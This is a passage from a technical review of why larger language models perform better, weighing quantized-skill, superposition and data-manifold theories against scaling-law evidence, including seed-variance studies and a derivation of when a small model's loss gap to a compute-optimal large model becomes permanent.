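The theory also predicts how large the groups should be. If the quanta's frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.083, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. The researchers measured a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the result roughly compatible with the theory.

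But that margin covers very different predictions. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, at which halving the excess loss would take 18 times as many parameters instead of 4,200 times. For slopes within 0.2 of that, the multiple would range from 5 to more than 30 million. The method was also inaccurate on the artificial problem, where it gave a slope of about −1.1 when it should have given −1.4.

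The clustering can't show that the groups are indivisible either, because the algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests. It also assigns each token to one group, which assumes that every token is monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption probably unrealistic. The groups are better evidence that a small model reuses mechanisms across related predictions than that it has 400 separate skills.

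### Many small pieces or none?

The theory's weak point is that a smooth curve can always be divided into steps. If the loss on a token falls gradually from 6 bits to 1 as models grow, the fall could be explained by five quanta worth 1 bit each, by fifty worth a tenth of a bit each, or by no quanta at all, only knowledge becoming more precise. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

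The power law doesn't settle the matter either, because other theories also predict one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how loss falls with more data from two properties of text: how quickly additional context makes the next token easier to predict, and how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. These predictions don't require a list of separate skills, and they agreed well with results from small language models on two datasets.

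The sharp drops are open to doubt for a different reason. Michaud and colleagues had only one model of each size, and two training runs with the same data and settings can turn out differently because they use different random seeds, which determine such things as the starting parameters. A sharp drop between two sizes might therefore be due to chance differences between the two runs. The researchers suggested training several models of each size to see whether the average loss across seeds fell smoothly.

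Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, did this on a large scale. In one experiment, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, networks that could add the longer numbers and networks that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one network per size would probably have seen a sudden jump.

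So the worry about noise was justified, but the noise was discrete. Averaging over seeds is therefore the wrong test, and the right one is to look at the spread of results. If 30% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the average improves gradually even though each network either has the skill or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used a continuous measure based on loss, so the clusters did not come from grading answers as simply right or wrong.

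They found something similar in a real language model. They reset the final layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and continued its training with 80 different seeds on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the level of chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around chance or better. The split was mainly between copies that had learned to answer in the required format and copies that hadn't, so the result concerns a skill and is only weak evidence about facts.

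*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on Pythia itself, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then the numbers from 1 to 8, and had to predict 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some of the smaller models never did. Within a training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models.

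The researchers traced the jumps to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy must already have had much of what it needed, so the new piece was smaller than the change in the model's answers suggests. The tasks were few and mostly involved finding patterns in the prompt, so the results don't show whether facts behave the same way.

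These results support the first hypothesis for some skills, but they count against a strict reading of the second. If models of the same size learn different things, size alone doesn't determine how far down the list a model gets. A small model's failure may be bad luck, and another model of the same size might have succeeded. Larger models are more likely to learn these skills, but smaller ones sometimes learn them too.

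### Looking beneath the average

A different line of work follows the loss on individual tokens during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve,

loss(t) ≈ c + d × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))],

where t is the point in training, c is the final loss, d is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and τ is the time at its centre. The function σ rises from 0 to 1.

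Many tokens had early drops and progressively fewer had later ones, following a power law. Early and late drops had similar shapes. The researchers used the distribution of drop times and a single typical shape to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell. They report that this also works when loss is plotted against the amount of data or the size of the model. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens were due to improve in a chosen stretch of training, the loss fell 11% faster.

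This is good evidence that a smooth average can hide differences in timing on real text, but weaker evidence that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces. The fitted curve has only one drop, so it cannot show whether a token improves in several steps, as most tokens did in Michaud and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. The drop is also gradual when λ is small, so a good fit doesn't necessarily mean a sudden change. Wang and colleagues present the curve as a simple way to find each token's main improvement and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

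Analyzing polygenic tokens requires a method that can separate several improvements on the same token. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) proposes one called POLCA. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension per parameter. POLCA selects directions in this space along which the loss curves steeply, then estimates how much of the change in each token's loss comes from movement along each direction. Tokens that improve at the same time along the same direction may depend on the same skill.

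The researchers tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the position of the digit, and at most 51% of the digits in any group required carrying a 1. With POLCA, the highest proportion was 97%, which showed that carrying was a distinct skill that was not visible in the total loss on each digit.

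Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They found groups with recognisable grammatical roles, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them.

This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of polygenic tokens, because it identifies the parts of an improvement instead of assuming them. But it has not yet shown that the parts are all-or-nothing, because the researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement accelerates most, and a gradual curve also has such a moment. The models were also small, and POLCA tracks improvement over training time rather than model size, so the experiments don't show whether larger models add further parts of the same kind.

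### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues treat the quanta as independent, so only their usefulness determines the order in which models learn them. They acknowledge that it might be more realistic to treat some quanta as depending on others. For example, a model can hardly learn to translate a word and then reverse its letters before it can do either step alone.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for such dependencies with 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. They followed nine models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The models usually learned combined tasks after their components. They also reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

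This is compatible with random timing, since models can learn individual skills early or late without greatly changing the order of 91 tasks. But the agreement disappeared when the researchers timed each task by when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. The stable order therefore depends partly on what score counts as having a skill.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds dependencies between quanta to the theory. In this version, a network tends to learn next the available quantum with the highest p/κ, where p is the fraction of examples that require the quantum and κ is the difficulty of learning it given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square numbers.

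Unlike a theory of gradual learning, this version predicts that the loss on a task combining two known quanta will fall in two steps, pausing between them at a level that can be calculated in advance. In an artificial task that combined two parity problems, the loss paused near the predicted half a bit before dropping again. Outside such tasks, nobody has the list of quanta needed to calculate the steps, and Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language.

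They also found that the quanta depend on the training data. When simple tasks and the tasks built on them appeared about equally often, networks learned the simple ones first. When the more complex tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of those first, apparently without building on the simple ones. Two models could therefore give the same answers using different quanta, and a larger model may not have all the quanta of a smaller one.

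The theory also lets rarer quanta take up more parameters than common ones. The exponent for parameters then becomes α/(1 + δ), where δ describes how quickly the number of parameters per quantum grows as quanta get rarer. With δ = 1.9, the measured exponent of 0.083 would match the measured slope of −1.24 exactly. Nobody has measured δ in a language model, so it is harder to count the approximate agreement in the Pythia experiment for or against the theory.

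Frequency may matter less than Michaud and colleagues assumed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure. Some procedures use only the sign of each number in the gradient, so the common task determines almost every adjustment until the network has learned it, and after that the rarer task does.

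To explain such results, they propose a model in which each skill is a direction in parameter space, and a network's level of skill is how far it has moved in that direction. The skills are separate, but the network can have any amount of each. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so improving one skill also changes others. A small network could then have many skills imperfectly, and a larger one could improve them by keeping their directions further apart.

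## The theory that larger models hold the same features more clearly

Features can crowd each other, as skills can, because a model can fit only as many feature directions at right angles to one another as its width. If there are more features than that, the model has to leave some out or let their directions overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition and the disturbance it causes interference.

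Larger models are usually wider, which could let them represent features that narrower models leave out or represent the same features with less interference.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model with a width of two has three features, A, B and C, and points them in directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, at a strength of 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If the model treats negative readings as zero, it gets all three features right. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. The model still gets the right two features, but at half their true strength.

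Alternatively, the model could put A and B at right angles and leave out C. Its readings for A and B would always be exact, but it would have no information about C.

The better choice depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each feature is present a fraction p of the time, independently of the others and always at a strength of 1, and that we measure error as the squared difference between each reading and the true strength. The overlapping arrangement has an average error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Leaving out C, and always guessing p for it, has an average error of p(1 − p). If each feature is present 10% of the time, the errors are 0.0165 and 0.09, so overlapping is much better. If each is present more than a third of the time, leaving out C is better. Superposition works best with rare features because they seldom occur together.

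Besides overlap, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that some fixed procedure can recover each feature from the activation to a stated accuracy.

### A toy model with thousands of features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied the same choice on a larger scale. They adapted a small network, introduced by Anthropic researchers in 2022, that is trained to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it.

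1. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is present with probability p_i, at a random strength between 0 and 2. Otherwise its number is 0.
2. The network compresses the input into m numbers, h = Wᵀx, where m is the width. Row i of the weight matrix W, written W_i, is the direction of feature i.
3. It reconstructs the input as y = ReLU(Wh + b). Here b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
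4. The loss is the squared difference between y and x, added up over the features and averaged over many inputs.

The largest experiments used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was present in each input.

The researchers controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With enough weight decay, the network represented only the roughly m most common features, and the directions for the rest shrank to almost zero length. This is weak superposition. Reversing the adjustment, so that it pushed the length of every direction towards 1, produced strong superposition, in which every feature had a direction. Because the researchers imposed each regime, these experiments don't show which one ordinary training would produce.

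### How the loss falls in each regime

Under weak superposition, suppose the network reconstructs the m most common features perfectly and always outputs zero for the rest. A missing feature costs nothing when it is absent. When it is present, it costs the square of its strength, which averages 4/3. The loss is therefore

L = (4/3) × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_n),

or the summed frequency of the features left out, multiplied by a constant. If the frequencies fall as 1/i^γ, with γ greater than 1, and n is much larger than m, the sum is roughly proportional to 1/m^(γ−1).

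This is the new-knowledge picture. The sum is the same as in the quantization model, with features in place of quanta, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Liu and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured losses, which were slightly higher than predicted because the networks did not learn exactly the m most common features.

Under strong superposition, the model represents every feature, so the loss must come from overlaps between the features' directions. The average size of these overlaps follows from geometry. Suppose all n directions have length 1 and are spread evenly across the m-dimensional space.

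- The squared lengths add up to n. Because the directions cover the space evenly, each dimension accounts for n/m of this total.
- So if we take the overlap of one feature's direction with every direction, including itself, the squares add up to n/m.
- The feature's overlap with itself is 1, which leaves n/m − 1 for the other n − 1 features.
- The average squared overlap is therefore (n/m − 1)/(n − 1), which equals (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

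For three features in two dimensions, this gives 1/4, which is the square of the overlaps of size 0.5 in the earlier example. When n is much larger than m, the result is close to 1/m.

Suppose that only feature j is present, at a strength of v. The reading for another feature i should be zero, but before the offset and the ReLU it is v(W_i · W_j). The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, so it also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues argue that the offsets and the ReLU don't change this rate. The argument also doesn't depend on a power law in the data. In networks with strong superposition, the fitted exponents were 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell in a straight line.

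If the smallest and largest of the main GPT-3 models, with widths of 768 and 12,288, represented the same features in evenly spaced directions, the typical overlap between two features would be about 0.036 in the small model and 0.009 in the large one. The large model would have no extra features, but it would read each one more precisely, with a quarter of the interference.

### Strongly and weakly represented features

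Even under strong superposition, the networks represented features differently depending on how common they were. The lengths of the features' directions fell into two groups, one slightly above 1 and the other slightly below. The longer directions belonged to the more common features, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. The overlaps of these directions were close to the smallest possible and shrank as the networks got wider.

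Only a limited number of features can be represented this way, because a space of m dimensions can hold at most m(m + 1)/2 directions that all overlap by the same amount. Roughly m²/2 of the 1,000 features were strongly represented, which is about 50 at a width of 10 and 760 at a width of 39. The remaining features shared a small part of the space and overlapped heavily with one another, and these overlaps did not necessarily shrink as width increased.

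This makes greater precision harder to distinguish from new knowledge. If two weakly represented features have nearly the same direction, the activation can show that one of them is present without showing which, much as in the case of the two colleges with similar names. Suppose a wider network moves the two features apart. The narrower network already had a direction for each feature, so in one sense the wider network has only made them clearer. But the wider network would pass a test of telling them apart that the narrower one failed, just as if it had learned something new.

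The weakly represented features also affect the scaling law. If their overlaps don't shrink, their contribution to the loss is proportional to the summed frequency of all features beyond the first m²/2, which falls as 1/m^(2(γ−1)). The researchers measured an exponent of approximately the larger of 1 and 2(γ − 1).

Liu and colleagues did not derive this rule. It is a little surprising, because when two falling quantities are added together, the one that falls more slowly usually dominates in the end. They suggest that training adjusts the directions so that the faster rate prevails. They also say that the division into two groups is too simple, and that features may just become more crowded the rarer they are.

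### The evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the output layer, which has one direction for each token. A token gets a high probability when its direction matches the model's final activation. The vocabularies contain more tokens than the models have dimensions, so the directions must overlap.

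No token's direction had a length near zero, which the researchers take as evidence of strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the researchers did not fit a line because the data were so noisy. This trend is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. It shows only that the models spread their tokens' directions widely.

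The researchers also measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^α + constant,

using the same C and α for every model but a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. From Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are near the 1 that strong superposition predicts.

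But wider language models usually have more layers as well, so a fit based on width alone also includes any benefit of depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two with the formula

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L0,

where D is the number of training tokens, ℓ is the number of layers, and the c's are constants that depend on the model family. For a fixed number of parameters, they calculate that the best shape has two thirds of its size-related loss in the width term and one third in the depth term.

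The depth term has its own explanation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of depth in language models and simple networks. As Liu and Gore describe the result, many layers do similar work, and their errors partly cancel. When ℓ independent errors are averaged, the squared size of the average is proportional to 1/ℓ. This averaging would also make a larger model more precise without giving it new features, although *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the earlier work did not explain why the layers are so similar.

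Liu and Gore found that their formula agreed with data from Pythia and from Hoffmann and colleagues' models. They concede that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is less conclusive, because the fit estimates three constants from six models. They also fixed the exponents in advance, so the agreement shows only that these exponents are compatible with the data.

### Does an exponent near 1 show which regime a model is in?

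The same exponent can arise in both regimes, depending on how quickly the frequencies of features fall.

| Frequency of feature i | Loss under weak superposition | Loss under strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | falls as ln(n/m), not as a power law | falls as 1/m |
| 1/i^1.5 | falls as 1/m^0.5 | falls as 1/m |
| 1/i² | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/m² |

An exponent of 1 therefore fits both weak superposition with frequencies that fall as 1/i² and strong superposition with any frequencies that fall no faster than 1/i^1.5. We can use it to tell the two apart only if we know the frequencies.

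Liu and colleagues measured token frequencies and found that the frequency of the i-th most common token is approximately proportional to 1/i. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model of width m that represented only the m most common tokens would leave out 37% of the text at a width of 768 and 12% at a width of 12,288. The omitted share falls by a factor of three, whereas a loss proportional to 1/m would fall by a factor of sixteen. So if tokens are the relevant features, the measured exponent is good evidence for strong superposition.

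The frequencies of facts and concepts are much less certain. The slope of Michaud and colleagues' clusters suggests that γ is 1.24. If so, and if a model can represent only m features, weak superposition predicts an exponent of only 0.24, and the evidence would again favour strong superposition.

However, a model's capacity for knowledge may depend, as the quantization model assumes, on its number of parameters rather than its width. The number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.5, so an exponent of 0.88 for width corresponds to about 0.35 for parameters. The quantization model produces that exponent if frequencies fall as 1/i^1.35, which is within the uncertainty of Michaud and colleagues' slope. The measured exponent is therefore evidence against the idea that a small model leaves out every feature beyond its width, but not against the idea that it lacks knowledge because it has too few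 parameters to store it.

An exponent of 1 also has a more general explanation, which Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) call variance-limited scaling in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. As a network's width m increases towards infinity, its predictions approach a limit, and this alone can make the remaining loss fall as 1/m. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls any power law with this exponent "trivial scaling". Liu and colleagues argue that this explanation applies when the dataset is fixed and the model is very large relative to it, whereas language models have too little capacity for everything in their data.

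### A direction for a word is not knowledge of a fact

Even if the output layer is in strong superposition, we can't conclude that a small model has all the factual knowledge of a large one. Any model that can output "Adams" needs a direction for that token, so the mid-sized GPT-3 models that answered "Washington" both times had directions for both names. Those directions may have been perfectly distinct. But the connection between "second president" and "Adams" has to form in earlier layers, and we can't tell from overlaps in the output layer whether it did.

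Shi and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They accept that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output layer, but say the measurements "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". They also stress that the 1/m result depends on how often features occur and on the assumption that the directions cover the space evenly. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

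Researchers could test the two theories against each other by training several series of models on artificial text in which some facts are much more common than others, and varying how steeply the frequencies fall. If small models leave out the rarest facts, changing this steepness should change the exponent. Liu and Gore predict that only the constants would change across a wide range of data. They allow that the exponent may depend on the data early in training, before the model's predictions become confident.

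*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes a similar contrast for training time. In its simplified model, the exponent of learning depends on the data only when features are not in superposition. This makes the theory more general, but it doesn't address Shi and colleagues' criticism that the theory lacks evidence from inside real language models.

### Leaving out some features and blurring the rest

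A network can also do both. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used the same toy model but varied its width and data instead of using weight decay to force it into one regime. Leaving out a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, whatever the width. Representing it causes interference, which decreases as the network gets wider. Narrow networks therefore left out many features, even when all the features were equally common. Wider networks represented more of them, and at a critical width they represented them all.

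Below this point, the loss fell slowly as width increased, and most of it came from missing features. Above it, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, and most of it came from interference. But even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. They lacked some features completely and represented the rest imprecisely. When some features were more common than others, the rarest appeared last.

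The critical width is roughly proportional to

E × ln(n/E),

where E is the average number of features present at once and n is the total number. With 50 present out of 10,000, this expression comes to about 265. Increasing the total a hundredfold, to a million, raises it only to about 495. The number of features a network has to handle at once therefore matters much more than the number it has to handle altogether.

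We can't say which side of this threshold a given language model is on, because we don't know how many features are present in it at once. Suppose there are a million features and the critical width is exactly E × ln(n/E). With 50 features present at a time, both the smallest and largest of the main GPT-3 models would be wide enough to represent every feature. With 500 present, the critical width would be about 3,800, so the smallest model would leave features out and the largest would not. The largest model would then have an advantage in both knowledge and precision. Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers might estimate such quantities indirectly from the loss.

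They also point to some evidence from language models. In a 2026 study, Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Models below a certain width reached a loss floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to features the models had discarded.

Comparing neurons across models can also make a clearer feature look new. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies neurons that respond alike in different models. In its mathematical account, models represent important features more cleanly and leave less important ones mixed together. A feature produces a matching pair of neurons only if its signal is strong enough relative to interference. A feature could therefore cross this threshold just by becoming clearer, and a researcher who counted matching neurons would record it as new.

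### Scaling as finer approximation

Precision has a different meaning in an older theory. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suggest that a network approximates a smooth function, and that a larger network does so in finer detail. The network is like a map that divides a country into squares and describes the temperature in each with a simple slope. Smaller squares make the map more accurate, but halving their sides takes four times as many. In d dimensions, it takes 2^d times as many cells.

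The scaling law follows in three steps.

1. A network with N parameters can fit about N cells, so the side of each cell, s, is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within a cell, the gap between a smooth function and a straight-line approximation is proportional to s².
3. The loss depends on the square of this gap, so it is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

The same exponent applies to a language model's loss once we subtract the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. Here d is the number of independent ways inputs vary that matter for the prediction, not the width of the network.

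Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured d from the distances between activations and found that it closely matched the value implied by the scaling exponent. But *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a simple example in which the loss follows a different law.

The results for language were also less clear. An exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but the researchers measured at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The theory allows for this, because the loss can fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the function has a simple structure. However, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 implies a d of only about 12, which makes the gap much larger. When the researchers used activations from a single passage of text, they measured a dimension of about 7, which suggests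 that no single value of d describes language well.

The theory also fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. It assumes that the right output changes gradually with the input, as it does when a model estimates the product of two numbers. Founding years don't follow this pattern, because knowing when one college opened doesn't help a model estimate when another with a similar name did.

Sharma and Kaplan themselves describe how a larger model could learn something new. The data might be shaped like a pancake, broad in most dimensions but very thin in one. Small models would ignore the thin dimension because they would gain little by dividing it, but a large enough model would begin to make distinctions along it.

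Bahri and colleagues call this kind of scaling resolution-limited, and show that for very wide networks the same law follows from a list of patterns that together make up the function. A larger model captures more of these patterns. Liu and colleagues note that if the strength of the i-th pattern falls as 1/i^γ, the law's exponent is γ − 1, the same as when a model under weak superposition leaves out its rarest features. So on this theory, the same improvement can count as greater precision or as the addition of missing parts, just as a blurred photograph can be described as having low resolution or as lacking its finest patterns.

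## What a small model never learns, however long it trains

The theories of scaling described so far concern what a model of a given size can hold. But real training stops after a finite amount of text, so a small model may lack something only because it needs more data than a larger model to learn it. To find out what size itself adds, we have to ask what a small model would still lack if its training never ended.

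### Undertrained or too small

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) make this question precise by comparing a large model that has finished an ordinary training run with a small model that has unlimited data.

Let L_C(N) be the loss of a model with N parameters after compute-optimal training, meaning that no other split of the same compute between parameters and data would give a lower loss. Let L_∞(N) be the loss that a model of that size would approach with unlimited data. There are two cases for a small model with N_s parameters and a large one with N_l.

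- The gap is learnable via data scaling if L_C(N_s) > L_C(N_l) but L_∞(N_s) < L_C(N_l). The small model is behind, but with enough data it would overtake the large one. It is undertrained.
- The gap is learnable via model scaling if L_∞(N_s) is greater than L_C(N_l) by more than a small margin, ε. The small model stays behind even with unlimited data. It is too small.

The comparison favors the small model, because the large model's data is finite. If the small model still performs worse, more data can't close the gap.

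In the GPT-3 family, the 175-billion-parameter model's size and data terms add up to about 0.31 nats by the earlier estimate. The 125-million-parameter model could never match that, even with unlimited data, because its size term alone is 0.72 nats. A model with 1.4 billion parameters has a size term of about 0.31 nats, so any larger model would eventually overtake the 175-billion-parameter model if trained on enough data. Even a model a hundredth of its size would do so, because the 175-billion-parameter model was trained on so little data for its size.

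### How much smaller is too small?

If the large model's training is compute-optimal, there is a simple answer from the scaling law L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens.

1. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters must therefore train on about 1% less data.
2. This change reduces the size term by about α percent and increases the data term by about β percent. At the best division of the budget, the two effects cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
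3. The data term is therefore α/β times the size term, and the large model's loss above L0 is (1 + α/β) × A/N_l^α.
4. With unlimited data, the small model's loss above L0 is A/N_s^α.
5. The small model stays behind if its loss in step 4 is greater than the large model's in step 3, which happens when

N_l/N_s > (1 + α/β)^(1/α).

The constants A, B and L0 cancel, so the threshold depends only on the two exponents. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is a size ratio of about 10. A compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters would have a lower loss than any model with fewer than about 10 billion, however long the smaller one trained.

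The exact figure depends on which exponents you use. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results on a different collection of web text and constrained α and β to be equal. The table also includes the corrected fit from the replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling*.

| Exponents | α | β | Size ratio beyond which the gap is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 10.4 |
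| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 10.1 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 6.8 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 |
| Quoted by Huang and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.51 | 4.0 |

A ratio of about 7 is more credible than 10. *Chinchilla Scaling* traced the poor fit of the published constants partly to rounding and partly to a fitting procedure that stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their training runs instead of summing them. The published constants also imply that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the replication's constants imply about 20, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Moving the replication's exponents up or down by one standard error gives ratios between about 6 and 8.

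By these constants, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) has a size term of 0.081 nats and a data term of 0.075. To reach a lower loss, a smaller model with unlimited data would need a size term below the total of 0.157, which takes about 11 billion parameters.

The exponents that Huang and colleagues attribute to the Chinchilla law seem to be a mix-up. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.51 as the rates at which the best model size (by one method) and the best amount of data (by another) grow with computation, not the rates at which loss falls.

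Huang and colleagues' argument also relies on α being greater than a third exponent, 0.34, which they give for how fast compute-optimal loss falls as models grow. But steps 3 and 4 show that the two losses fall at the same rate, α, and differ only by a constant factor. Their conclusion still holds, because a permanent gap requires only that the size term fall as models grow, but the correction changes how large the difference in size has to be.

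A more serious worry is that no experiment comes close to unlimited data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* tested extrapolations to as much as 50 times the computation, and the formula's predictions already became less accurate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact instead of contributing separate terms. On one set of runs, its error when extrapolating to more data was less than half the original formula's. The ratio of 7 depends on the terms being separate, so a different law would need its own derivation.

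Even within the original formula, the fitting procedure involves some guesswork, because it starts from a grid of initial values whose range and spacing are, as *Ambiguous Fits* notes, entirely heuristic. However, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts used to fit the law in four ways and found that its main results withstood sizable errors. So the exponents are probably about right for the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the law may not hold indefinitely.

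Even if it does hold, a permanent gap in total loss doesn't show what the small model is missing. In the earlier example of the founding years, models P and Q had almost the same loss. If neither could improve with more data, the larger model's permanent lead would consist of greater precision in P's case and new facts in Q's.

With longer training, a small model might close a gap in total loss with a large one by predicting common words a little better, yet never learn certain rare facts that the large one knows. We therefore need to look at separate tasks to see what the small model leaves out.

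### Which features a network keeps

Huang and colleagues built a simple artificial problem in which they could calculate this exactly. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers and belongs to one of up to 32 tasks. Each task has a set of features, which are directions in the input, and no two tasks share a feature. The correct output consists of the readings along the task's directions. Some features are stronger and account for more of the output.

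The network compresses the input to N numbers, where N is its width, then uses separate weights for each task to produce the output. It is linear, like the network in Saxe and colleagues' theory of how categories develop.

Let π be a task's frequency, the fraction of examples that belong to it, and let λ be the strength of one of its features. Leaving out the feature adds λ to the squared error on every example of the task, which comes to πλ when averaged over all examples. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility:

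utility = π × λ.

A network of width N has room for N features, and it minimises its loss by keeping the N with the highest utility. The researchers prove that no blend of directions gives a lower loss. A wider network therefore keeps every feature the narrower one did and adds those with the next-highest utility.

In this example, two tasks have frequencies of 0.85 and 0.15, and in both tasks the strength of feature j is 1/j² (1, 0.25, 0.11 and so on). The table shows which feature each additional unit of width lets the network keep, and how much of the variation in each task's correct outputs it can then reproduce.

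| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, 1st | 0.850 | 61% | 0% |
| 2 | common task, 2nd | 0.213 | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | rare task, 1st | 0.150 | 76% | 61% |
| 4 | common task, 3rd | 0.094 | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | common task, 4th | 0.053 | 87% | 61% |
| 6 | rare task, 2nd | 0.038 | 87% | 76% |

At width 2, the network does no better on the rare task than a baseline that always predicts the average output, so it has no knowledge of the task. At width 3, it reproduces 61% of the variation, which is new knowledge at the level of the task. At width 6, it reproduces 76%, which is greater precision on a task the width-3 network had already partly learned.

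Yet both times the network changed by adding one feature. If we list its features, both improvements are new knowledge, but if we list the tasks, only the first is. The answer depended on the choice of units in the founding years example too, but here we know the network's structure completely, and knowing exactly what a larger model has added still does not settle whether to call it new or more precise.

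Longer training also won't fix the width-2 network's failure on the rare task. The network could represent two of that task's features if it trained on that task alone, but on this mixture of data, replacing either of the common task's features with one from the rare task would increase the total loss.

In the simplest experiment, each of 32 tasks had a single feature, and each task was rarer than the one before. The theory predicted that a network of width N would learn the N most common tasks and none of the others, and the networks did almost exactly that. When tasks had several features, the calculated utilities also predicted each task's loss.

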